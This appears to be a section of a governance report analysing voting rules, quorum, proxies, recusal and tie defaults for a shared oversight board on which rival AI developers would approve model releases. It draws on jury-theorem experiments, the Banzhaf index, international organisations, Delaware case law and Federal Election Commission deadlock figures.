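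Bloc voting also weakens the argument. If A's representatives act on one shared assessment and B's on another, the board effectively has two voters. Even if A's assessment is worrying and B's is reassuring, the evidence is evenly balanced, so A has no reason to vote against its own assessment. The theory therefore applies more to a panel of independent experts than to a two-developer board.

Peter Coughlan objected in 2000 that real jurors can talk to each other, and that a split jury leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal. Both points apply to a board, which can discuss its evidence and take up a case again.

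### What happened in the laboratory

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Participants in groups of three or six had to decide whether the experimenters had chosen a mostly red jar or a mostly blue one. Each participant privately saw one ball, which matched the jar's main colour 70% of the time. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed a unanimous vote to choose one of the colours, which was equivalent to convicting. Some groups also held a non-binding straw poll before the vote.

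Under unanimity without a straw poll, people often voted to "convict" even when the ball they saw suggested acquittal. In groups of three, 36% of those who saw such a ball voted to convict, compared with a predicted 31%. In groups of six, 48% did, compared with a predicted 65%. So people voted strategically, but less often than predicted in the groups of six.

The group decisions fitted the theory less well. Unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. This is partly because people voted strategically less often than predicted. If six people vote against their evidence 48% of the time instead of 65%, the chance of a wrongful conviction falls from 19% to about 7%. Ordinary mistakes probably explain more of the difference, since under unanimity a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction. The experimenters could account for both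 the individual votes and the group results with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

Most participants honestly reported in the straw poll what they had seen. In the binding vote, they therefore no longer had to infer the others' evidence from the possibility that their own vote might be decisive.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules in groups of nine. Some groups could exchange messages freely before voting. In some sessions everyone wanted the right answer, and in others their interests conflicted.

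When participants in Goeree and Yariv's experiment could not exchange messages, the three rules led to clearly different results, roughly as theory predicts. In theory, if each of nine people has evidence that is right 70% of the time, a simple majority produces wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals at a rate of 10% each, while strategic voting under unanimity raises those rates to 20% and 48%. When participants could talk, most of the difference between the rules disappeared and the groups did better under all of them. Participants generally told the whole group truthfully what they had seen.

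These experiments' encouraging results about discussion may apply less well to developers. Participants gave away nothing of value by revealing a red ball, but a developer that shares a worrying test may reveal how its model works or give a rival grounds to delay the model. David Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed in 2006 that under unanimity, members can be relied on to share everything only if they all know that they have identical preferences, which competitors can't know about each other. Goeree and Yariv found honest sharing among people with conflicting interests, but they were playing for small sums and had no company secrets to protect.

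### Weighted votes and the Banzhaf index

The founders of a board could weight each developer's votes by its revenue, computing power or contribution to the board's budget, instead of giving all developers equal votes. But a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index measures power by how often a member's votes decide the result. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used it in 1965 to criticise weighted voting in local government.

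Calculating the index starts with listing every winning coalition, meaning every combination of members whose votes reach the threshold. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would fall short without that member. A member's index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 30 and C has 20, and a motion needs 51. The winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is critical to all of them. B and C are each critical only to their two-member coalition with A, because when all three vote together, either B or C could leave and the motion would still pass. A is therefore critical three times and B and C once each, which gives A 3/5 of the power and B and C 1/5 each, even though B has ten more votes than C.

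Changing the threshold redistributes power even if nobody's votes change:

| Threshold | Winning coalitions | A (50 votes) | B (30 votes) | C (20 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A+B, A+C, A+B+C | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 71 | A+B, A+B+C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 81 | A+B+C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At 71, C still has a fifth of the votes but can never change a result. The same thing happened on the county board of Nassau, New York, in 1964, where the town of North Hempstead had 21 of the 115 votes and a motion needed 58. The three largest members had 31, 31 and 28 votes, so any two of them could pass a motion, and none of them could reach 58 with only the smaller members' support.

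The index describes how members share power, not how easily the board can act. Three developers with equal seats have 1/3 each under both simple majority and unanimity, although any two can pass a motion under simple majority and all three must agree under unanimity. The index also treats every coalition as equally likely, which is often unrealistic. If Microsoft, OpenAI and Google shared a board equally, Microsoft's large holding in OpenAI might lead those two to vote together more often than either votes with Google. Google would then have less influence than its index suggests.

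ITER, the international experimental fusion reactor project, weights votes by contribution. According to Forethought, the European Union has 45.6% of the votes, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1% each. If a simple majority of weighted votes decided a question, the EU could win with any one partner, while the other six could win without the EU only if they all agreed. The EU would be critical to 62 winning coalitions, meaning that they would lose their majority without it, and each of the other members would be critical to 2. By this measure, the EU would have 84% of the power with less than half the votes.

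ITER requires unanimity for its budget, its choice of director-general, new members, amendments and changes in cost-sharing. On those questions, all seven members have equal power regardless of their voting weights. Forethought could not find the Council's rules of procedure, so it is unclear what threshold applies to other decisions. This arrangement could suit developers that want to reward the largest contributor without letting it control the important decisions. But ITER's members are building one machine together, whereas developers on a shared board would be voting on each other's products.

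Weighting votes by contribution also tends to favour the members that can most easily pay. In *The Global Democratic Deficit*, Druschke and Nievas (2026) compiled data on more than 60 international organisations. They found that voting power in the IMF costs low-income countries 26 times as much as it costs high-income ones, relative to the size of their economies, and that high-income countries hold 70% of the votes. If an oversight board sold votes at a fixed fee, each vote would likewise cost a start-up more than it would cost Google, relative to the size of the company.

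### Separate majorities at the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, protects important minorities without weighting votes. Its Council has 36 member states, each with one vote, divided into four chambers. Three chambers have four members each, drawn respectively from the largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, and the major exporters. Most of the remaining members are developing states, which form the fourth.

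The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, an ordinary decision of substance needs two-thirds of the members voting, and must not have a majority against it in any chamber. Three of the four large consumers can therefore stop a measure that the other 33 states support, although a two-two split in their chamber would not stop it. Opponents face a harder test when the Authority's expert commission has recommended a mining plan, because rejecting it takes both a two-thirds majority and a majority in every chamber.

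An AI board could make each developer a chamber, so that every motion would need each developer's separate consent. It could also put all the developers in one chamber and independent experts in another. On a board with three developers, no single company could then block a motion, but two together could, and so could a majority of the experts. A rule like the mining-plan rule would let the experts' recommendation stand unless both chambers rejected it.

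The chambers did not bring in the United States, which has never joined the Authority. Forethought suggests that the country refused to join without weighted votes. This seems too simple, because the US government signed the 1994 agreement that created the chambers but the Senate never approved membership.

### Which rules international organisations choose

Blake and Payton collected the original voting rules of 266 international organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans removed a few and added others founded up to 2014. Of the resulting 264 organisations, 122 (46%) use majority or supermajority voting with equal votes, 94 (36%) use unanimity and 48 (18%) use weighted votes.

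Bodies with more founding members are much less likely to choose unanimity. Blake and Payton estimate that a body that deals with neither economics nor security, and has no major power among its founders, has about a 50% chance of choosing unanimity with five founding members, 25% with fifteen and almost none with more than forty. Working on security raises the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Being a bank or fund raises the chance of weighted voting by 76 points, probably because a bank needs its largest contributors more than they need it.

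By this pattern, a board of two or three developers making decisions about their most valuable products would choose unanimity, or possibly weighted votes if one developer was indispensable. The data show which rules founders could agree on, but not whether those rules worked. They include only one rule for each organisation, the one its main body first used for ordinary decisions.

Many of these bodies rarely hold a formal vote. Blake and Payton argue that the voting rule still matters, because members who can see they would lose have little reason to force a vote. At the Inter-American Development Bank, which makes most decisions by consensus, sponsors have withdrawn loan proposals that lacked the votes to pass. A developers' board might likewise go years without a divided vote while its members bargained with the threshold in mind.

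Members that can be outvoted often insist on a right to leave. Daßler and colleagues found exit clauses in 41% of organisations with unanimity, 57% of those with majority voting and 77% of those with weighted votes. They explain these clauses as insurance for weak members, which will join without a veto only if they can leave when the others turn against them. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* makes the related point that vetoes have helped keep dissatisfied states from leaving, which is an argument for accepting some gridlock.

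If three developers chose a simple majority, each would have good reason to ask for an exit clause. The board could then lose a member just as it voted to stop that member's model. The International Criminal Court deals with a similar problem by requiring a year's notice of withdrawal and keeping a departing state bound in cases already under way. A board could do the same for any model it had begun to review.

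## Who gets to vote: quorum, absence, recusal and proxies

The thresholds discussed so far assume that every representative attends and votes. On a six-seat board, one person's illness can change the result.

Suppose A asks the board to approve its new model. A's three representatives vote in favour, one of B's is ill, and B's other two vote against. If a motion needs a majority of the votes cast, A's motion passes by three to two. If it needs the votes of four of the board's six members, it fails by one vote. B's two representatives can't pass a motion to forbid the release either, so the board is deadlocked and the default outcome applies.

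If one of A's representatives is away instead, and the board counts only votes cast, B's three representatives can order A to withdraw a model already on sale. Counting all six members protects both companies from this, but it gives an absence the same effect as a vote against the motion.

### Absence and abstention

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe two ways to calculate a majority. On a ten-member board with seven people present, a simple majority is six votes if the board counts all its members and four if it counts only those present. Their paper is mainly about boards that oversee one company, though they note that an outside board could contract with several.

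Corporate boards often require a majority of the members present. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, makes this the default, and so does the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for other states' laws (Cozen O'Connor, 2025). This rule differs from a majority of votes cast when a member attends but abstains. In the table, A's three representatives vote for a release and two of B's vote against it, while B's third is either absent or abstains.

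| A motion needs a majority of | B's third representative stays away | B's third representative attends but abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | Needs 3, gets 3: passes | Needs 3, gets 3: passes |
| Members present | Needs 3, gets 3: passes | Needs 4, gets 3: fails |
| All members | Needs 4, gets 3: fails | Needs 4, gets 3: fails |

If the board bases the voting threshold on the number of members present, B's third representative can block the release by attending without voting, but not by staying away. Walking out in protest would help A, because A would then need three votes instead of four.

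Counting only votes cast lets B allow a release without vouching for it. B's engineers may have found nothing wrong with A's model but be unwilling to call it safe based on a rival's tests. If all three of B's representatives abstain, the motion passes by three votes to none. Under the other two rules, it fails unless at least one of B's representatives votes in favour. But if most members abstain, counting only votes cast lets very few people decide a serious question. The founders could require a minimum number of votes in favour, but a minimum of four would again require A to win a vote from B.

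A board can also forbid abstention on all decisions or only on some. Schuett and colleagues point out that members may want to abstain because they feel poorly informed, are uncertain, or mildly disapprove but don't want to oppose the motion openly. On a safety board, uncertainty is arguably a reason to vote against a release, so forbidding abstention might make some members more cautious, but it might also push others into supporting their employer.

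### Quorums and surprise votes

A quorum is the minimum number of directors who must be present for the board to act. Delaware's default is a majority of all directors, and a company's by-laws can usually lower it to one-third. On a six-seat board, the default quorum is four, and three of those four can pass a motion. With a one-third quorum, two directors are enough, so A's representatives could meet by themselves and approve A's model.

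Any quorum above three prevents this on a two-developer board. A majority quorum offers less protection when three developers have three seats each, because the quorum is then five and A and B can supply six people without anyone from C. Requiring at least one representative from every developer would protect C.

In *Palisades Growth Capital II, L.P. v. Bäcker*, Slights (2020) ruled on a fight for control of QLess, a queue-management software company. Founder Alex Bäcker and his father held two of the five board seats, two investors held one each, and an independent director held the fifth. The directors had dismissed Bäcker as chief executive and hired a replacement, who was due to join the board. One investor's director then resigned, and the independent director unexpectedly resigned the day before a scheduled meeting, leaving the Bäckers with a two-to-one majority.

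At that meeting, Bäcker told the new chief executive and the proposed director for the vacant investor seat to leave the call. With his father's support, he then dismissed the chief executive, took back the job himself and changed the quorum rules. The judge voided these decisions because the Bäckers had deceived the other directors into attending, although he did not find that Bäcker had clearly broken the agreement on board seats. If the quorum had required a director from each investor, the vacant seat would have prevented the votes. An AI developer shouldn't rely on a court for similar help, because corporate directors owe duties of loyalty to their company, whereas representatives on a board created by contract may owe the other developer only what the contract specifies.

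Requiring notice of meetings also protects against surprise votes. In *Schroder v. Scotten, Dillon Company* (1972), a faction called a special meeting to remove the chairman and install its own officers. One director received no notice and didn't attend, and the Delaware court held that everything done at such a meeting was void.

The rule is different for a limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible form of business that the developers might choose for a joint board. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, unless the company's agreement says otherwise, the managers can act without a meeting or prior notice if enough of them sign to pass the decision at a meeting of all the managers. On a nine-seat board with a simple majority, A and B could sign a decision about C's model before C knew of the proposal.

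If a quorum requires representatives from every developer, any developer can stall a vote by staying away. This adds little power on a two-developer board where each developer has three seats and a motion needs four of six votes. Either developer could attend and block the motion anyway, though staying away spares its representatives from having to explain why. On a three-developer board that decides by simple majority, two developers could outvote the third, but the quorum rule would let the third prevent the vote by not attending. Each developer would then have a veto that the founders had left out of the voting threshold.

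The founders could discourage boycotts by dropping the quorum at a second meeting, held perhaps five days after the first. If they also counted only votes cast, developer A could then approve its own model by three votes to none. If they still required four votes, developer B could keep blocking the motion by staying away. No quorum rule can prevent both surprise votes and stalling on a two-developer board, because requiring B's representatives to be present stops A from holding a surprise vote but lets B stall.

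Schuett and colleagues warn that setting a quorum or majority too high could bias a board towards inaction. For a board that approves releases, a high quorum is therefore cautious only if releases stay blocked until the board approves them.

Vacant seats, like boycotts, can stop a board from acting. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a company whose sole remaining director had granted himself 25 million shares and an annual salary of $150,000. The board had three seats, so one director was not a quorum and had no power to do either. This rule prevents a sole remaining director from taking control, but a developer could also use it to stop a shared board from meeting by leaving its own seats vacant. Vacancies have left the US Federal Election Commission without a quorum in much the same way. A deadline for filling seats would need a consequence if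 missed, such as letting an independent body make the appointment.

### Proxies and substitutes

The simplest way to deal with absence is to let members join by phone. Delaware's corporation law counts directors as present if they join a call on which everyone can hear one another. But some evidence about a frontier model may be too sensitive to discuss over an ordinary line, and a representative may be too sick to join. In those cases, the board could allow proxies.

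An instructed proxy must vote as the absent member has directed, while a discretionary proxy decides after hearing the discussion. Either could be someone from the same developer or the other one. The founders could instead name substitutes in advance to attend and vote as full members when someone is absent. The table shows what happens if one of B's three representatives is absent.

| Arrangement | Balance of votes | Confidentiality | Discussion |
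|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed proxy, held by a colleague | Three votes each | Nobody new sees the evidence | The vote is fixed before the meeting |
| Discretionary proxy, held by a colleague | Three votes each | Nobody new sees the evidence | The colleague can respond to the discussion but casts two votes |
| Instructed proxy, held by A's representative | Three votes each, if A's representative obeys | A learns B's vote in advance | The vote is fixed before the meeting |
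| Discretionary proxy, held by A's representative | A controls four votes | Nobody new sees the evidence | A's representative decides for B |
| Named substitute | Three votes each | One more person sees the evidence | A different person takes part |

A voting instruction can become outdated during the meeting. Suppose B's absent member has told a colleague to vote against releasing A's model, and A then offers to remove the feature that worried her. The colleague must either vote against a motion the absent member might now support or guess what she would want. A discretionary proxy avoids this, but it could let one of B's representatives attend alone and cast three votes. The board could prevent that by allowing each person to hold only one proxy.

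Giving A's representative a discretionary proxy would undermine the equal-seat board, since A could then pass motions alone under a simple majority. Even if the proxy came with voting instructions, A's representative could fail to cast the vote or claim that the instructions didn't cover an amended motion. A company would probably agree to such a proxy only if it trusted its partner or wanted the same result.

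Substitutes are usually the best option because they preserve both the balance of votes and the number of people thinking about the decision. Their main drawback is the risk to confidentiality, since each substitute must see a rival's unreleased test results often enough to follow the case. The founders should name substitutes well before any vote. Otherwise B could replace a sceptical representative with a compliant one for the meeting where her vote mattered.

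Schuett and colleagues list intermediate options, such as allowing proxies only for illness or for less important decisions.

### When one person casts three votes

Proxies can keep developers' votes equal while making the board's judgement worse. Suppose each of developer B's three representatives correctly judges whether a model is safe 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a majority is right 78.4% of the time. If one representative casts all three votes, B's position is right only 70% of the time.

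The gain from having three representatives instead of one shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes, and disappears if they always reach the same judgement. Representatives who work for one company may have read the same internal report and may overlook the same things. Suppose each is right 70% of the time, and that they reach the same judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. Their majority is then right 74.2% of the time, so they get only half the gain they would get by always judging independently.

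Majority voting is also more accurate than one person's judgment only when members are right more often than not. If each member misjudged a new kind of risk 60% of the time, a majority of three would be right in only 35% of cases, compared with 40% for one person.

The effect on the full board can be larger than the effect on B's own position. In the earlier example with six independent votes and a threshold of four, the board approved 7% of dangerous models and blocked 26% of safe ones. If one of B's representatives casts all of B's votes, those rates rise to 20% and 32%. If she mistakenly approves a dangerous model, only one of A's three representatives has to make the same mistake for the motion to pass.

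These figures assume that people vote on their own judgement. If B's headquarters tells all three representatives how to vote, using proxies loses nothing at the meeting, because one person casts the same votes that three would have. How much the founders should worry about proxies therefore depends on whether they expect their representatives to deliberate or to vote as their company instructs.

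### Why company directors usually can't vote by proxy

Company law generally expects directors to deliberate. In *Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph Co* (1915), a Delaware Court of Chancery case, two factions each claimed to run the same company, and one relied on a board meeting whose minutes listed an absent director as present. He had received no notice of the meeting but signed the minutes afterwards. The judge held the meeting invalid, explaining that directors cannot vote by proxy or make up for their absence by approving the decisions later. He wrote that each director should have the benefit of "not only the vote, but the voice of every other director".

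The same judge accepted proxies at the company's founding meeting, where two of the three founding shareholders had sent a Miss Murphey to vote for them. Shareholders may generally vote in their own interest, so it matters less who casts their votes, whereas directors owe the company and each other their personal judgement.

A developer's representative on an oversight board partly fills both roles. If she is there to protect her employer's interests, she resembles a shareholder, and the case against proxies is fairly weak. If the board claims to decide on the evidence whether a model is safe, her colleagues are as entitled to her judgement as Waples's colleagues were to his.

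Whether board members can vote by proxy may depend on the board's legal form. Delaware courts have barred corporate directors from using proxies, as the National Law Review explains, and California's nonprofit laws ban them expressly. Delaware's LLC law, however, lets managers vote by proxy unless their agreement provides otherwise. Two developers could therefore have opposite proxy rules simply because their lawyers chose different kinds of entity.

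Even in an LLC, an agreement to vote as a bloc doesn't let one person cast everybody's votes. Abner (2026), a business litigator, describes a March 2026 Delaware ruling about a company with three managers. Two had promised to vote "in the same manner" as the founder. The founder later signed a decision on their behalf that removed them from the board. The court held that a proxy must clearly appoint someone to act for another person, which the promise didn't do. It also rejected the founder's argument that a proper vote would have been futile. If two of B's representatives miss a meeting, the third can't claim their votes merely because B always votes as a bloc.

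Delaware law lets a corporate board name some of its directors as alternate committee members, who replace anyone absent or disqualified. The statute has no equivalent for the full board. Two developers could use the committee rule by giving a joint company a larger board, with perhaps five directors from each, and delegating release decisions to a committee of three from each. The remaining four directors would be available as alternates, already bound by the same duties and confidentiality rules.

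Delaware corporations can also give directors unequal numbers of votes. Developers could try to write a rule giving each company three votes, however many of its representatives attend. This would preserve the balance without proxies, but one person could cast all three votes, with the loss of judgement described above.

### How Meta's Oversight Board replaces absent members

Meta's Oversight Board is an independent body that decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Schuett and colleagues reported in 2023 that it banned proxies and restricted abstention, and its June 2025 by-laws keep both rules (Oversight Board, 2025).

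For general business, a majority of all members is a quorum, and a motion needs a majority of those present. With 22 members, the number Schuett and colleagues gave, twelve would be a quorum and seven of them could pass a motion. Members may abstain from these votes.

The rules are stricter for decisions about posts. A panel of five hears each ordinary case, and all five must take part and vote. If a member can't attend, the board reschedules the discussion or replaces them. A member with a conflict of interest must withdraw. The board thus puts full participation ahead of speed, although it aims to decide ordinary cases within 90 days.

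An equal-seat board could copy the requirement that everyone votes, but replacing members would be harder. The Oversight Board has a pool of members who don't represent Meta, and it normally assigns them to cases at random. Its code of conduct lists current or former employment at Meta as a conflict of interest. By that standard, a developer's employees would have to withdraw from any vote on its models.

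Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that frontier developers should set up independent bodies of this kind. Both are members of the board, which they say has made more than 200 decisions that bound Meta. The board has also sought to work with AI companies, but Meta has not moved forward with the idea, according to Quartz (2026). Such work would require changes to the board's governing legal documents.

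### Recusal on a two-developer board

Developer A's employees have a conflict of interest when the board votes on A's model. Schuett and colleagues write that members with a conflict must abstain, and that conflicts could have an outsized effect on small boards. On a board shared by two developers, A and B, recusing A's three representatives leaves the decision to B's representatives.

If a motion needs only a majority of votes cast, two of B's three representatives can approve or forbid the release of A's model. If it needs four of all six members, B's representatives can't approve the release even if they all agree, and the default outcome always applies. To avoid this, the founders would have to lower the threshold for these votes, which would give B sole control.

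Recusal can also leave a board without a quorum. If four people must attend and A's three have withdrawn, B can't hold a valid vote. Delaware's corporation law avoids this by allowing directors with a conflict to count towards the quorum. On an oversight board, though, A's representatives could still stop the vote by staying away if the quorum couldn't be met without them.

Delaware law doesn't automatically require a conflicted director to withdraw. It protects a deal between a company and one of its directors from certain legal challenges if the director discloses the conflict and a majority of the disinterested directors approve, even if those directors are too few for a quorum. If most of the board has a conflict, this protection requires approval by a committee of at least two disinterested directors. A shareholder vote or proof that the deal is fair can also protect it.

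The statute's definition of a disinterested director could exclude B's representatives as well as A's. It rules out anyone with a material interest in the deal, including an interest in avoiding a loss, and B's employees may have such an interest if A's model would take customers from B. The law was not written for competitors judging each other's products, but the same reasoning suggests that recusing only A's representatives would be one-sided. Recusing both groups would leave nobody to vote. This would have been a problem for GPT-4, because OpenAI and Microsoft both had a stake in it.

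A two-developer board without independent members should probably let A's representatives vote. Recusal is usually meant to stop people from approving their own work, but a threshold of four out of six already prevents that. The board could still recuse individuals with a personal stake, such as an engineer who led the model's training or an executive whose bonus depends on its launch. A substitute from A would keep the votes equal and remove the personal conflict, but the corporate conflict would remain.

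Adding a third developer, C, gives A a second possible supporter, but B and C may both compete with A. If A withdraws its three representatives from a nine-seat board that requires seven votes, the remaining six can't pass anything.

Full recusal becomes practical once a board has enough independent members. On the thirteen-seat board based on Hassabis's proposal, both companies' representatives could recuse themselves and leave the decision to the seven independents. The founders would have to set the quorum at seven or lower and the voting threshold at four of those seven.

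Alternatively, each developer could appoint outsiders instead of employees. Under Delaware law, employment can disqualify a director, but appointment by an interested party isn't enough by itself to prove a conflict. A's appointees could then vote on A's model with a better claim to independence, though they might still want to please the company that could reappoint them. Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms, removal only for cause, and funding that the company can't take back.

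## What happens when the vote is tied

Even when all six representatives on A and B's board attend and vote, they can split three to three. If each is equally likely to approve or refuse a release, and nobody influences anyone else, the six can vote in 64 equally likely ways. Twenty of those are ties, so the chance of a tie is 31.25%. If each developer's representatives vote as a bloc, the vote can go only four ways, two of which are ties, so the chance rises to 50%.

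Ties are less common when most models look safe, but bloc voting still makes them more likely. If each representative has a 90% chance of approving, six independent voters tie 1.5% of the time and two independent blocs tie 18% of the time. Adding seats doesn't help if the members of each bloc still vote together. If approval and rejection are equally likely, ten independent voters tie about 25% of the time, while two blocs of five still tie half the time.

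These figures assume that A and B reach their positions separately and by the same standard. If A always supports its own models, the board ties whenever B's bloc opposes one of them.

### What a tied motion decides

Under ordinary parliamentary practice, a motion fails on a tied vote because it has no majority. Which side the rule favors depends on what the motion proposed.

| Motion | Effect of a tie |
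|---|---|
| Approve the release of a new model | The model stays unreleased |
| Object to a release that will otherwise go ahead | The developer releases the model |
| Withdraw a model already in service | Customers keep using the model |
| Renew a permission that is about to expire | The model goes out of service |

When both companies vote as blocs, whoever words the motion can decide the case. Suppose the charter has no default outcome. B moves that the board approve A's new model, then votes against its own motion, which fails three to three. B announces that the board has not approved the release. A then moves that the board object to the release and votes against that motion, which also fails three to three. A announces that the board has not objected. Both announcements are true, but A still doesn't know whether it may release the model.

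The founders can prevent uncertainty about tied votes by stating in the charter whether a tie blocks or permits a release. The charter should also cover motions that would change the timing of a release. For example, if a tie permits release, a tied vote on a motion to delay by 30 days for more tests lets the developer release the model at once.

No tie rule can treat release and refusal equally and also guarantee a decision without favouring some voters. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 about votes between two options. May set four conditions:

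- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Every voter counts equally, which is called anonymity.
- Both options count equally, which is called neutrality.
- If the options are level or one is ahead, a voter who moves towards the level or leading option makes it win, which is called positive responsiveness.

May proved that simple majority voting is the only rule that meets all four conditions. But his theorem allows "tie" as a final result. A safety board needs a definite result, because the developer either may release the model or may not.

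Suppose A's three representatives vote for release and B's three vote against it. Now suppose all six switch sides. The count is still three to three, so anonymity requires the same result. But switching every vote has the same effect as swapping the two options, so neutrality requires the opposite result. Neither "release" nor "refuse" can satisfy both requirements.

A fixed default for ties violates neutrality. If a tie blocks release, then release needs four votes and refusal needs only three. The other conditions still hold, since all six representatives' votes count equally and an extra vote for release never makes release less likely. A chair's casting vote would violate anonymity instead, because the chair's vote would count for more than the others.

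Neutrality is important in an election because two candidates have an equal claim to fair treatment. Release and refusal have no such claim, so if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the founders have good reason to favour the option that avoids it.

### Which default causes less harm

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of screening projects: a "hierarchy", in which both reviewers must approve a project, and a "polyarchy", in which either reviewer can approve it alone. A two-developer board with bloc voting works like a hierarchy under a blocking default, because A and B must both vote for a release. Under a permitting default it works like a polyarchy, because a model stays off the market only if both vote against it.

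Suppose each of the two developers approves 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent. Under a blocking default, the board releases 81% of safe models (0.9 × 0.9) and 4% of dangerous ones (0.2 × 0.2). Under a permitting default, the board stops a model only if both developers refuse it. Both refuse 1% of safe models (0.1 × 0.1) and 64% of dangerous ones (0.8 × 0.8), so the board releases 99% of safe models and 36% of dangerous ones.

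The next table applies these rates to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Mistake | Blocking default | Permitting default |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models refused, out of 900 | 171 | 9 |
| Dangerous models released, out of 100 | 4 | 36 |

Under the blocking default, the board refuses 162 more safe models and stops 32 more dangerous ones, or about five more safe models refused for each additional dangerous one stopped. The blocking default is therefore better if a harmful release is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

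The two defaults lead to different results only for the 194 models on which A and B disagree. Of these, 32 (about 16%) are dangerous, compared with 10% of all models, so a tie is mild evidence of danger. If the board tossed a coin after every tie, it would release 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, the same rates as either developer deciding alone. The coin would be neutral, but the board would get no benefit from the second review.

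The figure of five depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, a harmful release must do about 56 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal before the blocking default is better. A permitting default could then be reasonable for a model that might produce embarrassing answers. But the ratio can easily exceed 56 for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since the harm from refusal is mostly lost sales and delayed benefits to users.

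A refusal is also less final than a release, because A can revise a refused model and ask again, but nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. This favours a blocking default, but repeated requests can get around it. If A submits the same dangerous model five times and the developers judge it afresh each time, its chance of being approved rises from 4% to 18%. A board with a blocking default should therefore require new evidence or a changed model before it votes again.

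### If the developers' judgements are not independent

A and B may use the same public tests, hire from the same small group of specialists and overlook the same dangers. They may also vote according to their commercial interests. The table shows how some of these possibilities change the results, again assuming that one model in ten is dangerous. The last column shows how many times worse a harmful release must be than a wrongful refusal for the blocking default to be better.

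| How A and B vote on A's models | Released under blocking default | Released under permitting default | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 81% of safe, 4% of dangerous | 99% of safe, 36% of dangerous | 5 |
| Same judgement half the time, otherwise independently | 86% of safe, 12% of dangerous | 95% of safe, 28% of dangerous | 5 |
| Independently on safe models, same judgement on three-quarters of dangerous ones | 81% of safe, 16% of dangerous | 99% of safe, 24% of dangerous | 20 |
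| A approves everything, B judges honestly | 90% of safe, 20% of dangerous | All models | 1.1 |
| A judges honestly, B refuses everything | None | 90% of safe, 20% of dangerous | 40 |

If A and B share half their judgements, the blocking default releases three times as many dangerous models as it would if they judged independently. The cost ratio stays at five because ties fall by the same proportion for safe and dangerous models. If the shared mistakes mostly concern dangerous models, as they might if neither company's tests detect a new kind of risk, the ratio rises to 20 and most ties would hold up safe models.

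Commercial interests matter more than shared tests in these examples. If A votes for every model it builds, a default that permits release after a tie gives no protection, because A's votes are enough to produce a tie. If B votes against every model A builds, a default that blocks release keeps all of A's models off the market. The better default therefore depends partly on whether the founders worry more about an eager developer or an obstructive rival, which depends on what each company stands to gain.

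Neither of the last two rows fits Microsoft and OpenAI well. Because both wanted to release GPT-4, the choice of default would probably have made little difference.

### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign-finance law, has the best-documented record of ties on a board with this structure. It has six seats, no more than three commissioners may belong to one party, and most important actions need four votes (Garrett 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). Democrats and Republicans have usually held three seats each, although one recent commissioner was an independent who often voted with the Democrats. This arrangement closely resembles A and B's board, which has six seats and needs four votes to act.

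Enforcement usually begins with a complaint. The commission's lawyers recommend whether to find "reason to believe" that somebody broke the law, and four commissioners must agree before the agency can investigate or seek a settlement. If the commissioners split three to three, the accused campaign or donor normally faces no further action, so a tie in effect permits the conduct.

The deadlock rate depends on which cases one counts. Petersen and Hunter, two Republican commissioners, reported that 49 of the matters closed after discussion in closed meetings in 2016 had at least one split vote. That was 65% of the 75 matters discussed in those meetings, but 36% of all 137 matters closed that year.

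The figures in the table come from three sources. The Congressional Research Service wrote *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)* (2009) for members of Congress. Commissioners on opposite sides of the dispute wrote the other two. Ravel, who wanted more enforcement, wrote *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (2017), and the Republicans Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor wrote *Supplemental Responses* to answer questions from a House committee. "Matters under review" are the more complex enforcement cases.

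| What the source counts | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters under review halted by a deadlock | July 2008 to June 2009 | 13.1% | Congressional Research Service |
| All enforcement cases halted by a deadlock, including routine fines | July 2008 to June 2009 | 5.9% | Congressional Research Service |
| Substantive votes that deadlocked | Matters closed in 2016 | 30% | Ravel |
| Matters with at least one deadlocked vote | Matters closed in 2016 | 37.5% | Ravel |
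| Matters that closed because of a deadlock | Matters closed in 2016 | 12.5% | Ravel |
| Matters discussed in closed meetings with at least one split vote | April 2019 to April 2023 | 64% | Cooksey and colleagues |
| Matters discussed in closed meetings that split on every substantive vote | April 2019 to April 2023 | 14% | Cooksey and colleagues |

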